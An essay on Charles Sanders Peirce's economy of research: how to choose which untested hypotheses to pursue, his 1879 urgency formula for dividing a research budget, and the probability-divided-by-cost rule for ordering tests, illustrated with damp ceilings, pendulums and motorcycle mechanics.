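# The economy of research and the choice of which untested hypotheses to pursue

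## Why hypotheses must be chosen before they are tested

The economy of research is the study of how to gain the most valuable knowledge from limited money, time and energy. The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named the subject. Much of it concerns which hypotheses to test, and in what order, when there are too many to test them all. A hypothesis here is a proposed explanation that nobody has tested yet, or that has not passed enough tests for people to believe it. Philosophers of science now discuss the same decision as a question of pursuitworthiness, or how much an idea deserves further work, judged before anyone does that work.

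Peirce founded pragmatism, the philosophy that ties an idea's meaning to its practical consequences, but he earned his living as a scientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he worked from 1859 to 1891 for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, where he measured the earth's gravity with pendulums, often of his own design. The job ended because some in Congress objected to funding pure research, and perhaps also because Peirce spent extravagantly.

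### More explanations than anyone can test

Any set of facts admits many explanations. In 1903 Peirce imagined a physicist who comes across something new in the laboratory. A conjunction of the planets might have caused it, or the dowager empress of China might have happened to pronounce some word of mystical power at the same time a year earlier. Peirce put the number of possible hypotheses at "trillions of trillions", with only one of them true, in a passage that Mohammadian quotes in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*. Even his deliberately silly examples would account for the phenomenon if they were true, so requiring a hypothesis to fit the facts does very little to shorten the list.

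A laboratory that tested a thousand hypotheses a day would need about 2.7 million years to test one trillion, and real tests are far slower. Peirce (1901), in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, remarked that disproving a single hypothesis fairly often takes the whole working lives of several able men. His best-known statement of the problem comes from a 1903 lecture (*Collected Papers*, volume 5, paragraph 602, cited as CP 5.602). "Proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood", he said, while checking each one takes a great deal of time, energy and money. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, quotes the rest of the sentence, where Peirce adds the loss of other ideas that the same resources might have produced. Economists would call this loss an opportunity cost.

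Two radio astronomers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, faced a small version of this problem in 1964. While using a horn-shaped antenna to study radio waves from the Milky Way, they picked up a faint noise even when they aimed at dark sky. Mohammadian goes through the explanations they tried. New York City was close by, so they pointed the antenna at it and found the city too weak a source. Pigeons had nested in the horn, so they removed the pigeons and washed out the droppings, but the noise stayed. A recent nuclear test in the Pacific might have caused the noise, but its effects would fade, and a long period of observation showed no significant change. Turning an antenna takes little effort, cleaning one takes more, and waiting for radiation to decay takes patience. The explanation that finally held up, leftover heat from the Big Bang, was not on their list, and they heard of it in a casual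 conversation.

Inquirers must choose which hypotheses to test before the evidence comes in, because the evidence comes from the tests. Peirce admitted that this looks nearly hopeless if there are trillions of possible hypotheses. Unless the human mind has some power of guessing right, he wrote, we would do better to give up trying to learn the truth, however urgently we need it. So the inquirer has to trust that such a power exists. Peirce compared the inquirer to a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined, and who therefore plans on the assumption that it can be captured.

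That is a reason to hope, but not evidence that the hope is well founded. Peirce thought the record seemed to prove a guessing instinct in two subjects, the general workings of mechanical forces and the ways in which people and some animals think and feel. In other subjects he had only the hope. Even if his most optimistic estimate was right, and a physicist comes close to the correct hypothesis after two or three guesses, or a dozen at the very most, the physicist would still have to choose which hypothesis to test first. Eleven of the dozen may be wrong, and if disproving one of them takes several careers, the order in which they are tested may decide whether anyone now living learns the answer.

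### Abduction, deduction and induction

The choice comes at a particular point in inquiry, which Peirce divided into three stages in 1901. An everyday example shows how they fit together. A householder wakes to find a damp patch on a bedroom ceiling that was dry the day before. The mains water pipe in the loft above may be leaking, the roof may be letting in rain, or warm air from the bedroom may be condensing on the cold plaster.

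Abduction is the step of adopting a hypothesis on probation because it would explain surprising facts. A householder who finds a damp patch has some reason to suspect a leaking pipe, since a leak would make the patch unsurprising, but has not yet concluded that the pipe is leaking. In a 1903 lecture, Peirce said that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to be tried. He thought that people had been slow to learn this restraint. On his account, the earliest Greek scientists considered their work done once they had found a likely explanation, and Aristotle's physical hypotheses were just as unfounded, though he at least added a "perhaps". Scientists came to treat the need for testing as an axiom only after repeated disappointments, first in astronomy and then in other sciences.

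Deduction is working out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were true. If the mains pipe is leaking, the water meter will creep forward overnight with every tap shut, the patch will grow even in dry weather, and the insulation around the pipe will be wet. The householder can work out these predictions before checking any of them. Deduction matters because Peirce held that the entire meaning of a hypothesis lies in its conditional predictions about experience, so an inquirer has nothing to check in an explanation without them.

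Induction, in Peirce's scheme, means testing the hypothesis by comparing its predictions with what happens. (In everyday use it means, more narrowly, generalising from examples.) The householder writes down the meter reading at night and looks again in the morning. The hypothesis yields several predictions, and Peirce advised starting with the one that seems least likely to come true. This saves money, because a single experiment can refute a hypothesis outright but can establish only a trifling one. The householder could predict that the ceiling will still be damp tomorrow, but a leaking roof would give the same result, so the householder would learn nothing from being right. The meter, however, would be unlikely to move with every tap shut unless water were escaping somewhere.

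If the meter has not moved, the pipe is very probably sound, and the householder returns to abduction with one more fact to explain. If it has moved, the hypothesis has survived but is not proved, since a toilet cistern that never stops filling would also turn the meter. The householder then returns to deduction for another prediction and climbs into the loft to feel the insulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these returns to abduction and deduction as feedback loops. Peirce allowed a hypothesis a standing among the results of science only after one prediction after another had come true, including the unlikely ones.

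All the new content enters through abduction. Peirce described the other two kinds of inference in a manuscript of *A Neglected Argument* (1908): "Deduction Explicates; Induction evaluates". A householder who never thinks of condensation won't get the idea from reading the meter, however often they read it. Similarly, Penzias and Wilson could have gone on scrubbing their antenna indefinitely without finding the explanation for its noise.

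According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, philosophers now mostly use "abduction" to mean a way of assessing theories, in which being the best available explanation justifies believing a theory, but the idea of a best explanation does not appear in Peirce's own writings on abduction. Scholars also disagree about whether Peirce meant abduction to generate hypotheses or to select among existing ones, and Mohammadian argues that he meant both.

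### Where an idea comes from, whether to work on it, whether to believe it

People often confuse three questions about a hypothesis: where it came from, whether it is worth pursuing, and whether it should be believed. The economy of research is about the second question.

In an episode from particle physics, which Nyrup takes from Allan Franklin, all three were settled at different times. In the 1950s physicists were puzzled by certain decays. Judged by mass, the products came from one kind of particle, but parity conservation, roughly the principle that nature treats a process and its mirror image alike, ruled this out. At a conference in 1956 physicists proposed one explanation after another, until the chairman "felt that the moment had come to close our minds". He meant that they had enough ideas and should think about how to test them. Experimenters then tested whether these decays violate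 parity, and in 1957 found that they do, which surprised most physicists. Physicists had been right to spend time and money testing an idea that most of them expected to fail, and they came to believe it only after seeing the results.

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers had no settled category for the decision about which hypotheses to pursue, which falls between conceiving an idea and testing it. William Whewell had made room for it in 1840. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes how he separated the "happy thought" from its development, and both from its verification. Later philosophers used two categories, usually associated with Hans Reichenbach. The "context of discovery" covered how scientists come by their ideas, including through dreams and lucky accidents, and many philosophers left it to psychology. The "context of justification"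 covered whether the evidence supports an idea, which philosophers treated as their own subject. Decisions about what to work on were grouped with discovery.

Nyrup argues that the two-way division had combined several different contrasts, including those between thinking of a theory and checking it, and between how research actually went and how a philosopher would reconstruct it. I think this did some harm, because it put budgeting under the same heading as inspiration. Colleagues can criticise a physicist for spending three years and a large grant on the wrong experiment, but not for failing to have a flash of insight. In 1977, Larry Laudan brought back the question of which theories to pursue when he distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it.

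Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, or as the best available, while pursuing an idea means developing, applying and testing it, without having to believe it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) borrow a fuller definition of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who included stating a hypothesis more precisely, relating it to other hypotheses and trying it in new areas. He explicitly left out believing the hypothesis, or even believing it probable.

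The hypothesis most worth testing first is not always the one most likely to be true. Nyrup finds the opposite assumption even among many of the philosophers who reopened the subject in the 1950s and 1960s, and he rejects it. Suppose a householder with a damp ceiling thinks the roof is a likelier cause than a leaking pipe. Inspecting the roof means hiring a roofer, while checking for a leaking pipe takes only two readings of the water meter. It makes sense for her to check the meter first, even though she still thinks the roof is the likelier cause.

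Whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on who would pursue it and what their goals are. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, propose a general scheme in which working on X is rational for Y exactly when it helps to achieve a set of goals, Z. X may be a theory, an instrument or a suspected correlation. Y may be one scientist or a whole community, and Z may include practical goals as well as knowledge. The scheme does not specify which goals to have or how much help is enough, so it cannot settle any actual case, but it can reveal when people who disagree have different Ys in mind. It also shows that the best choice can depend on the budget. Suppose a research centre considers two theories most promising and a third slightly less so. If one of the top two would use up all the money, the centre may do better to fund the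 other together with the third.

Peirce required that a hypothesis be testable and that it explain the surprising facts. He left the choice among hypotheses that met these requirements to economy, which he divided into cost, the value of the thing proposed in itself, and its effect on other projects. Value included the reasons for expecting a hypothesis to be true, among them what he called likelihood, its agreement with what the inquirer already thinks. The effect on other projects included caution (splitting a hypothesis into parts and risking one at a time), breadth (the range of phenomena it would explain) and incomplexity (simplicity). Later philosophers have added signs of promise, such as how quickly researchers are solving problems with an idea, and have tried to calculate an expected epistemic gain, the value for knowledge of each possible result weighted by its probability. All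 of these must be estimated before the test, and people may be bad at estimating them.

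## Peirce's rule for dividing effort among questions

Peirce treated the economy of research mathematically more than twenty years before his 1901 advice on testing hypotheses. In his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, he asked how someone with a fixed budget and several unanswered questions should divide the money between them. The Note was printed in 1879 in the appendices to Patterson's *Report of the Superintendent of the United States Coast Survey*. *Operations Research* reprinted it in 1967, and it also appears in volume 7 of Peirce's *Collected Papers* (CP 7.139–157).

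### What precision is worth and what it costs

The Note describes a result by its probable error, r, meaning that the result is as likely to be wrong by more than r as by less. If a surveyor reports that a valley is 10 kilometres wide with a probable error of 0.4, there is an even chance that the true width lies between 9.6 and 10.4 kilometres. Precision, s, is 1/r, so it rises as the probable error shrinks.

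Peirce valued precision by the waste it prevents. People who are unsure how much to do will do more than necessary, to be on the safe side. A contractor who has to lay a pipe across the valley, for example, will order extra pipe in case the valley is wider than the survey says. The contractor may also be guessing how much pipe the bends will use up. Independent errors combine through their squares, so Peirce wrote the total uncertainty as c√(a + r²), where c is a constant and a can stand for the uncertainty that comes from everything else. Differentiating this, and multiplying by the cost of the wasted effort, gives the usefulness of a small reduction in r:

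U = h · r/√(a + r²)

Here h measures how expensive the waste is. If the width is the only real uncertainty, a is close to zero and U is close to h, so each metre of error removed saves the same amount. If a is large, U is nearly proportional to r, and measuring the width more precisely hardly helps.

In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce illustrated a large value of *a* with a spoof survey by the humorist John Phoenix, who found the distance from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores by adding two parts. Phoenix measured one part at great expense and with absurd precision, and took the other from a driver's guess. If the guess had a probable error of 0.5 miles and the measurement one of 0.1 miles, the total would have a probable error of about 0.51 miles. A perfect measurement would only reduce that to 0.5 miles.

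For the cost of precision, Peirce went to the theory of errors. When an investigator averages independent observations, the probable error falls with the square root of their number. Halving the error takes four times as many observations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The total cost therefore grows with s², and the cost of the next small gain in s grows with s itself:

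V = k · s

The constant k reflects how expensive the investigation is. Peirce knew that real observations rarely fit the formula exactly. They often share costs, since a party already camped on a hilltop can take more readings cheaply, which makes precision cheaper than the formula implies. They also often share errors, since a faulty instrument distorts every reading in the same way, which makes precision more expensive. He supposed that the two effects would balance in the long run but gave no argument for it.

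As an investigation goes on, each further gain takes more effort and is worth less, or at best no more. Peirce's example was William Wollaston, who made very important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray when chemistry was new. By Peirce's day, he said, a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them. He thought the same happens over a lifetime, with learning getting harder and less worthwhile "until we are glad to sleep in death".

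### The most urgent question comes first

Economic urgency is the ratio of the usefulness of the next small gain in precision to its cost. Since s = 1/r, a small reduction dr in the error raises s by dr/r². Each unit of s costs k·s, or k/r, so the reduction costs k·dr/r³. It is worth h·r·dr/√(a + r²). Dividing the worth by the cost gives

urgency = (h/k) · r⁴/√(a + r²)

Peirce's rule is to work on the most urgent question until its urgency falls to that of the next, then to work on both at rates that keep their urgencies equal, adding a third question when they fall to its level, and so on. If one question is more urgent than another, moving a dollar from the less urgent to the more urgent one gains more than it loses. A promising new problem therefore gets all the attention until it is no more urgent than the rest.

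Suppose a contractor has two valleys to cross, A and B. The value of a is close to zero for both, so urgency is (h/k)·r³. The probable error is 0.4 kilometres for A and 0.2 for B. A kilometre of survey work costs the same in both, but B needs pipe that costs four times as much, so h/k is 1 for A and 4 for B.

| Stage | Error of A | Urgency of A | Error of B | Urgency of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.400 | 0.064 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
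| After work on A alone | 0.317 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
| After work on both | 0.159 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.004 |

The surveyors work in A first, even though the contractor stands to waste twice as much money on B. Reducing B's error by a metre would save four times as much as reducing A's by a metre, but it would cost eight times as much because the surveyors have already measured B more precisely. Bringing A's error down to about 0.317 takes roughly 59 per cent more observations there than they have made so far. From then on, they work in both valleys, spending about two and a half times as much on B as on A.

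Peirce remarked that our ignorance of a question has between three and four times the economic importance of its value or its cost, referring to the powers in the formula. Doubling h or halving k doubles the urgency, while doubling r multiplies it by eight to sixteen. Three of the powers come from the cost side, since reducing the error by a given amount costs k/r³. The usefulness side adds no further power when a is negligible and almost one when a is large. So the rule favours questions we know little about mainly because learning more about them costs less, and to a much smaller extent because the knowledge is worth more.

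A large value of a still lowers a question's urgency overall. If the contractor's guess about the bends in valley A were so poor that a was 0.84, A's urgency would be 0.0256 and the surveyors should start with B.

The rule can also be written in terms of the money already spent on a question. When a is negligible, doubling the total spending cuts the urgency to about 35 per cent of what it was, and when a is large, to about a quarter. Suppose two questions matter equally, but an equally accurate observation costs eight times as much for one as for the other. Under the rule, the expensive question receives twice as much money as the cheap one and still ends up with twice the probable error. If a funder put all the money into the cheaper question, some of it would buy precision that was not worth the expense.

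Peirce drew a diagram for dividing a budget between two investigations. The length of a horizontal line represents the whole budget, with spending on one question measured from the left end and spending on the other from the right. Each question has a curve showing how its urgency falls as spending on it rises, and the point where the curves cross shows how to divide the budget. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, calls the Note the first piece of modern scientific research in all of economics because of this graphical technique, the novel method of argument and the ratio of marginal utilities. His claim is about method and doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the formula to divide a research budget.

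### Timing a pendulum

The Note's practical example comes from Peirce's pendulum work for the Coast Survey. A reversible pendulum can swing from either end, and its periods in the two positions together give the strength of gravity. An observer with a fixed amount of time has to decide how to divide it between swinging the pendulum with the heavy end up and with the heavy end down.

An error in timing affects the result more when the heavy end is down, because the calculation multiplies each period by the distance from the support to the centre of mass, which is longer in that position. Peirce found that if the experiment were free of certain disturbances, the observer should divide the time between the two positions in proportion to these distances. With distances of 70 and 30 centimetres, ten hours would be divided into seven with the heavy end down and three with it up. An even split would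 take 11.6 hours to reach the same precision. To follow the rule, Peirce suggested starting and stopping at the same widths of swing in both positions. His formula gives equal times under a different pattern of errors.

More observations do not always help, however. In the 1870s several European surveys hung their pendulums from a tripod made by the Repsold firm. The tripod swayed slightly as the pendulum swung. Peirce measured this movement at Geneva in 1875 and found it large enough to explain why two determinations of gravity at Berlin disagreed. Other members of the international pendulum committee had thought the movement unlikely, and one of them reported the following year that the Swiss stand did not sway at all. Even years of observations on the Repsold tripod would have produced an average that converged on a wrong value.

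The Note allows for this when it compares two methods of measuring the same quantity. Each method has an accidental error, which shrinks as observations accumulate, and a constant error, which does not. If the budget allows only a few observations, most of them should use the method with the smaller accidental error. If it allows a great many, that method will be close to the limit set by its constant error. The other method should then get more of the observations, unless the other method's constant error is much larger. Peirce added that cost is again the smallest consideration.

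### New money for new fields

Many years later, in notes for a memoir, Peirce imagined someone providing an unrestricted fund for research (CP 7.160). He thought existing research should continue for as long as it has trained people, instruments and a working plant, but that new money should go mainly to opening up new fields. He expected new fields to be more profitable, and to stay profitable for longer. The formula leads to the same conclusion, since r is large in a new field.

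The urgency rule doesn't account for setup costs, though. In the 1879 Note, Peirce says that improvement is cheap at the beginning "after the initial expenses are once paid", but in a new field those expenses may be most of the total cost. In later notes, he concedes that when people start from dense ignorance, the first additions to knowledge cost more than they bring in, and that the return then rises to a maximum before it falls. Half a telescope shows nothing, so a funder who looked only at the next small step would never pay for the first half. The funder has to compare whole projects first, including their setup costs, and can use the urgency rule only for later spending.

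Peirce applied similar reasoning to the choice between advancing knowledge and spreading it. He concluded that for the time being research should get only one or two per cent of what was spent on education, although his sympathies were all with research. He argued that spreading knowledge helps science because it trains future researchers and increases the general wealth that pays for research.

### What the rule takes for granted

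Returns to research are less smooth than the 1879 formulas imply. Peirce later described the usefulness of further knowledge as "saw shaped", falling in general but with sudden peaks, and gave Lord Rayleigh's work on the density of nitrogen as an example. Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds, and the difference led to the discovery of argon. Chemists already knew the density of nitrogen quite precisely, so the formulas would have given a more precise measurement low priority. Peirce came to regard the laws of research economics as general tendencies with frequent exceptions. A funder would be sensible to reserve some money for measurements that the formulas rank low, since nobody can predict where the next peak will be.

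The rule also needs a common measure of usefulness. A contractor can measure wasted pipe in money, but it is much harder to say how much waste a better theory of volcanoes would prevent. In *Economy of Research*, a shorter discussion in the first volume of the *Collected Papers*, Peirce suggested that knowledge is more valuable to science the more trouble it saves in obtaining other knowledge. This helps in valuing a table of star positions that other astronomers will use, but only if someone can estimate the value of the later discoveries. One of Peirce's six reasons for his own pendulum work did not depend on usefulness. He argued that gravity is a fundamental quantity, which a survey ought to measure whatever the practical demand.

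Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, points out that modern formulas which subtract a project's cost from its expected gain require both to be in the same unit, such as dollars, and he doubts that this is possible for foundational research. Peirce's rule doesn't require a common unit when the budget is fixed. Only the order of the urgencies matters then, so it is enough to compare the usefulness of one answer with that of another. Deciding how large the budget should be requires the harder step of converting usefulness into money.

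The value of r depends on the unit of measurement, so we can't use it to say whether we are more ignorant of a valley's width than of a rock's age. If the surveyors recorded valley A in metres, its r would be 400 instead of 0.4, but the urgency would stay the same because h/k would shrink by a factor of a billion. Peirce's remark about the importance of ignorance therefore works best for a single question as research on it proceeds, or for two questions that share a unit.

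The Note also adds up the usefulness of separate investigations as if the value of each answer did not depend on the others. Peirce corrected this in *Economy of Research*. If one piece of knowledge can replace another, having the first makes the second less worth pursuing. If two are useful only together, it may be worth continuing with both long after either alone would have stopped being worthwhile.

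Finally, the rule assumes that the aim is to find the truth. Peirce observed drily that the economics are entirely different for someone seeking personal distinction, and that such investigators seemed to understand this well enough already (CP 7.157). Fischer cites a modern example from the philosopher Remco Heesen, in which scientists gain more credit by publishing additional results than by checking that their existing ones can be reproduced. Another careful repetition may have almost no value to such a scientist, even if it is what the field most urgently needs. A funder who hands out money according to the rule therefore can't expect the researchers to go on following it.

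### Data and hypotheses

The Note is about making measurements more precise, and its results may not carry over to hypotheses. Fischer reports that Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer argued in *Pursuitworthy data collection in the geosciences* (2026) that Peirce's account of what is worth pursuing was aimed at data rather than at hypotheses or theories. They connect the account with his work as a government-funded geoscientist.

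This argument fits the Note very well, since all the Note's worked cases concern quantities. Wible likewise describes it as a model of the economics of greater precision. Peirce did extend the term "probable error" to the inexactness of non-quantitative results, and he said that an analogous proposition about usefulness must hold for them, but he did not derive one. The argument fits his later writings less well. In 1901 he explicitly made economy the basis for choosing among hypotheses, and when he complained about the cost of verification in 1903, he was complaining about a flood of hypotheses. It seems more likely that he started with data and later extended the idea to hypotheses than that he never meant it to cover them.

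The formulas do not extend to hypotheses, because hypotheses respond to evidence differently. The probable error of an average shrinks steadily as independent observations accumulate, but a single observation can refute a hypothesis outright, and a successful test can leave an inquirer less certain than before. Suppose a geologist gives a hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true, and it then passes a test that it was sure to pass if true and had a one in nine chance of passing if false. The probability rises to 50 per cent. The geologist has learned a good deal, but was fairly confident before the test that the hypothesis was false and now has no idea whether it is true. Further work on the hypothesis may have become more urgent, whereas in the Note, work on a single quantity can never become more urgent as data accumulate.

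The third and fourth powers of r, then, do not show how much an inquirer's doubt about a hypothesis should count. The argument for moving money to wherever the next portion will do the most good still applies, since it does not depend on how errors shrink, but the inquirer has to estimate the benefit again after each test. For a hypothesis, this requires knowing how probable it is and what it would cost to test, and the Note has no term for that probability.

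## Cost and likelihood in deciding what to test first

Peirce discussed both cost and likelihood in a 1901 essay on how to draw history from ancient documents (CP 7.218–222). He argued that because a hypothesis will presumably fail, an inquirer should choose an order of testing in which little is lost when it does.

Peirce names three economic considerations: cost, value and effect on other projects. Cost covers money, time, energy and thought. Value means the reasons for expecting a hypothesis to be true, which differs from usefulness in the 1879 Note, where the term meant what an answer would be worth. The effect on other projects matters mainly because the inquirer will probably need another hypothesis after this one. When testing one hypothesis neither helps nor hinders testing the next, cost and value are enough to set the order.

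### Cheap tests first

Peirce thought that a hypothesis that takes few resources to test should be tested early, even if there is hardly any other reason to consider it, because ruling it out leaves fewer to consider. His example was the decipherment of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia and Persia. He said that scholars early in that work took up one or two hypotheses that nobody had considered likely, and soon refuted them "with great advantage". He did not identify the hypotheses or the advantage, so the example illustrates his advice but gives it little support.

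In a 1903 lecture, Peirce said that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the inquirer should try the quick one first, even if it seems a good deal less likely. In *On the Justification of Abduction* and the other memoirs he outlined in 1902, he went further and advised adopting a very easily refuted hypothesis at once to "have done with it". He added that the inquirer should hold it in good faith in the meantime. Someone who tests an idea only to get rid of it may do the experiment carelessly and reject a true hypothesis.

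A cheap test is worth running only if it could show that the hypothesis is false. In *§22. The Uncertainty of Scientific Results*, Peirce says the best hypothesis is the one an inquirer can most readily refute if it is false, and that this advantage far outweighs "the trifling merit of being likely". Anyone can check a horoscope against the week's events for free, but it is usually so vague that no event would count against it.

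Mohammadian points out that philosophers of science now usually look for merits such as simplicity and broad scope in a theory, but not for a low cost of testing, which Peirce considered most important. Some philosophers believe that those merits make a theory more likely to be true. Peirce did not claim that a hypothesis is more likely to be true because it ranks high in the order of testing. He thought that someone would eventually suggest the true hypothesis however carelessly inquirers chose, and that good choices only brought this about at less expense.

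### Likelihood as preconceived opinion

Peirce divided the reasons for expecting a hypothesis to be true into instinctive and reasoned ones. The instinctive reasons depend on the power to guess right, and in the 1901 essay he claimed that scientists had seldom needed more than two or three guesses on fundamental questions. He had heard that Kepler tried nineteen orbits for Mars, but replied that this did not fairly describe Kepler's work and that the question was not fundamental. The second reply weakens his claim, since he could have said the same about any question that took many guesses.

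The good reasoned grounds are known facts that make a hypothesis objectively probable. If a roofer's records showed that leaking roofs had caused half the damp ceilings in a street of old houses, a householder there would have such a fact. Without facts like this, a hypothesis may still seem likely, but according to Peirce this only means that it agrees with the inquirer's preconceived ideas. He gave this agreement a little weight. Preconceived ideas presumably come from some experience, so following them should save something in the long run.

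He then took most of this back. He called likelihoods "treacherous guides" and wrote that nothing has wasted as much time and resources in research as inquirers becoming so attached to them that they forget every other factor. He thought inquirers do better to ignore a likelihood, or nearly ignore it, unless it is very well grounded.

He had two reasons. First, he distrusted the numbers people attach to their expectations. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2017) quotes his complaint that subjective probabilities express only how well a new suggestion conforms "to our prepossessions", which he considered the source of most human errors and of all the worst ones. Second, scientists are trying to find the mistakes in their preconceived ideas, and they won't find many if they test only hypotheses that agree with those ideas. In 1956, for example, testing hypotheses in order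 of likelihood would have put parity violation near the end of the list.

Peirce did allow an exception in 1903, when he said that likelihood may justify putting off a test if it is unmistakably objective and good inductions strongly support it. If a man came to him claiming to turn lead into gold, he would reply, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." He insisted that even here likelihood would count only because it affects the economy of money, time, thought and energy. Watching the alchemist might take only an hour, but that hour would almost certainly be wasted.

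This exception is hard to confine to alchemists. If a one-in-a-billion chance makes an hour's test a poor use of time, then a one-in-fifty chance makes it a somewhat worse use of time than a one-in-five chance. Peirce had good reason to distrust badly founded estimates of probability, but an inquirer who has a well-founded one would waste time or money by ignoring it.

### Probability divided by cost

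Peirce did not give a formula for weighing likelihood against cost, but mathematicians found one in the 1950s while working on other problems. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces it to an exercise about looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes, in a 1957 book by Richard Bellman. The same rule had appeared a year earlier in work on scheduling.

Suppose exactly one of several hypotheses is true, each has a conclusive test with a fixed cost, and the inquirer stops on finding the true one. Take two neighbours in the queue, A and B, with probabilities p(A) and p(B) and costs c(A) and c(B). Swapping them makes no difference to the tests before and after the pair, because the inquirer reaches those tests in exactly the same cases as before. If A goes first, the inquirer never pays for B when A is true, which saves p(A)·c(B) on average. If B goes first,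 the average saving is p(B)·c(A). A should therefore go first when

p(A)·c(B) > p(B)·c(A), or p(A)/c(A) > p(B)/c(B)

A queue of hypotheses costs least to test when it runs in descending order of probability divided by cost, because whenever a hypothesis stands directly in front of one with a higher ratio, swapping the two lowers the queue's cost.

The householder with the damp ceiling can use this rule. Suppose she puts the probability of a leaking roof at 0.5, of condensation at 0.3 and of a leaking pipe at 0.2. She measures the cost of each test in hours of work that she must do or pay for. A roofer's inspection takes 10 hours, a test for condensation takes 2, and reading the water meter at night and again in the morning takes 1. Suppose for now that all three tests are conclusive.

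| Hypothesis | Probability | Cost of test | Probability divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Condensation | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Leaking roof | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

If she follows the ratios, she always pays 1 to read the meter. She pays 2 for the condensation test in the 80 per cent of cases where the pipe is sound, and 10 for the roofer in the 50 per cent of cases where the cause is neither the pipe nor condensation. The expected cost is 1 + 1.6 + 5, or 7.6. If she goes in order of probability, she always pays for the roofer, and the expected cost is 10 + 1 + 0.2, or 11.2. Following the ratios therefore saves her about a third, even though she first tests the hypothesis she thinks least likely.

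Her probabilities could be badly wrong without changing this order. A roofer costs five times as much as a test for condensation, so checking the roof before condensation would make sense only if the roof were more than five times as likely to be the cause. Peirce's advice also fits the rule, as long as the hypothesis that takes three days to test is more than a tenth as likely as the one that takes a month.

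She may also have left the true cause off her list. If there is an even chance that she has, the three probabilities are halved. The best order stays the same, because the swapping argument doesn't depend on the probabilities adding up to one. But the order matters less, because half the time she will pay for all three tests in any order. The expected costs become 10.3 and 12.1.

### Mechanics and motorcycles

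Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, compared the rule with the habits of experienced motorcycle mechanics. For each of five symptoms, two mechanics gave the order in which they would check the possible causes, and estimated how probable each cause was and how many minutes it took to check. A third mechanic declined to give any rules, saying he could locate the fault by looking and listening.

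One of the mechanics listed four causes for an engine that idles badly. By his own estimates, an air leak was the most likely, at 53 per cent, and it took 15 minutes to check. No other check was quicker. Yet he checked for it third, after a 30-minute check for a clogged jet that he thought only 11 per cent likely. His order would take 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the order given by the ratio of probability to checking time. Sorting the causes by probability alone would also have averaged 32 minutes, and sorting them by checking time alone would have averaged at most 36.

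Over all the symptoms, the rule cut the expected time by an average of 14 per cent. Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated the times from the mechanics' own estimates, for which the rule provably gives the best order, so it could not have done worse than the mechanics. The 14 per cent therefore measures how far the mechanics' habits departed from their stated beliefs. A garage might save more or less, depending on how accurate the estimates are. The rule was still faster when the estimates were too high or too low by a factor of up to about two and a half.

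The mechanics' cost estimates differed by up to a factor of three, but the mechanics agreed about which checks were quicker. They disagreed about probabilities, and even about which causes were more common. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest that mechanics at dealerships mostly see new motorcycles while those in garages see older ones, so each may have been right about the motorcycles he saw. An estimate can thus faithfully summarize someone's experience and still mislead on a different machine, which is roughly the problem with likelihood that Peirce warned about. With so few mechanics, though, this is only a hint that people judge costs better than probabilities.

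When Kalagnanam and Henrion showed the two mechanics the new test orders, one agreed they were better, while the other preferred to follow a causal path through the engine. The researchers thought it quite plausible that mechanics' habits had developed to earn money by taking as long as a customer would find reasonable.

### The least expected prediction

After choosing a hypothesis, inquirers still have to choose which of its predictions to check. Peirce advised beginning with the one that seems least likely to come true (CP 7.206). Probability theory supports this advice, though it sounds perverse for someone who hopes the hypothesis is right.

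Let p be the probability of the hypothesis before the test, and let f be the chance that the prediction would come true even if the hypothesis were false. If the hypothesis guarantees the prediction, then after a successful test its probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the probability p that a hypothesis is true is 0.5, and that a true hypothesis would always pass either of two tests, so failing either one refutes it. If a false hypothesis would pass the harder test 10 per cent of the time, passing that test raises the probability to 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. If a false hypothesis would pass the easier test 70 per cent of the time, passing that one raises it only to 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. The harder test also exposes a false hypothesis nine times out of ten, compared with three times out of ten for the easier test.

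The hypothesis has a 55 per cent chance of passing the harder test and an 85 per cent chance of passing the easier one. The harder test is therefore close to Peirce's recommendation in *§22. The Uncertainty of Scientific Results* that each hypothesis be "as near an even bet as possible".

A hypothesis would have to pass seven of the easier tests in a row to raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.91, assuming the results are independent. False hypotheses would often fail early, so an inquirer would need about five tests on average. The harder test is therefore the better choice if it costs three times as much as an easy one, but if it costs ten times as much, the inquirer should run the easy tests. Cost limits how far to follow Peirce's advice, just as it limits how much weight to give likelihood.

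The prediction should be unlikely if the hypothesis is false, but not if it is true. Peirce made this clear in 1902, when he told the investigator to think of the most surprising observable *necessary* consequence of the hypothesis and to test it the next morning. If a prediction has only a 50 per cent chance of coming true when the hypothesis is true, and a 10 per cent chance when it is false, a failed prediction lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.36. After the expense of the experiment, the inquirer still cannot discard the hypothesis.

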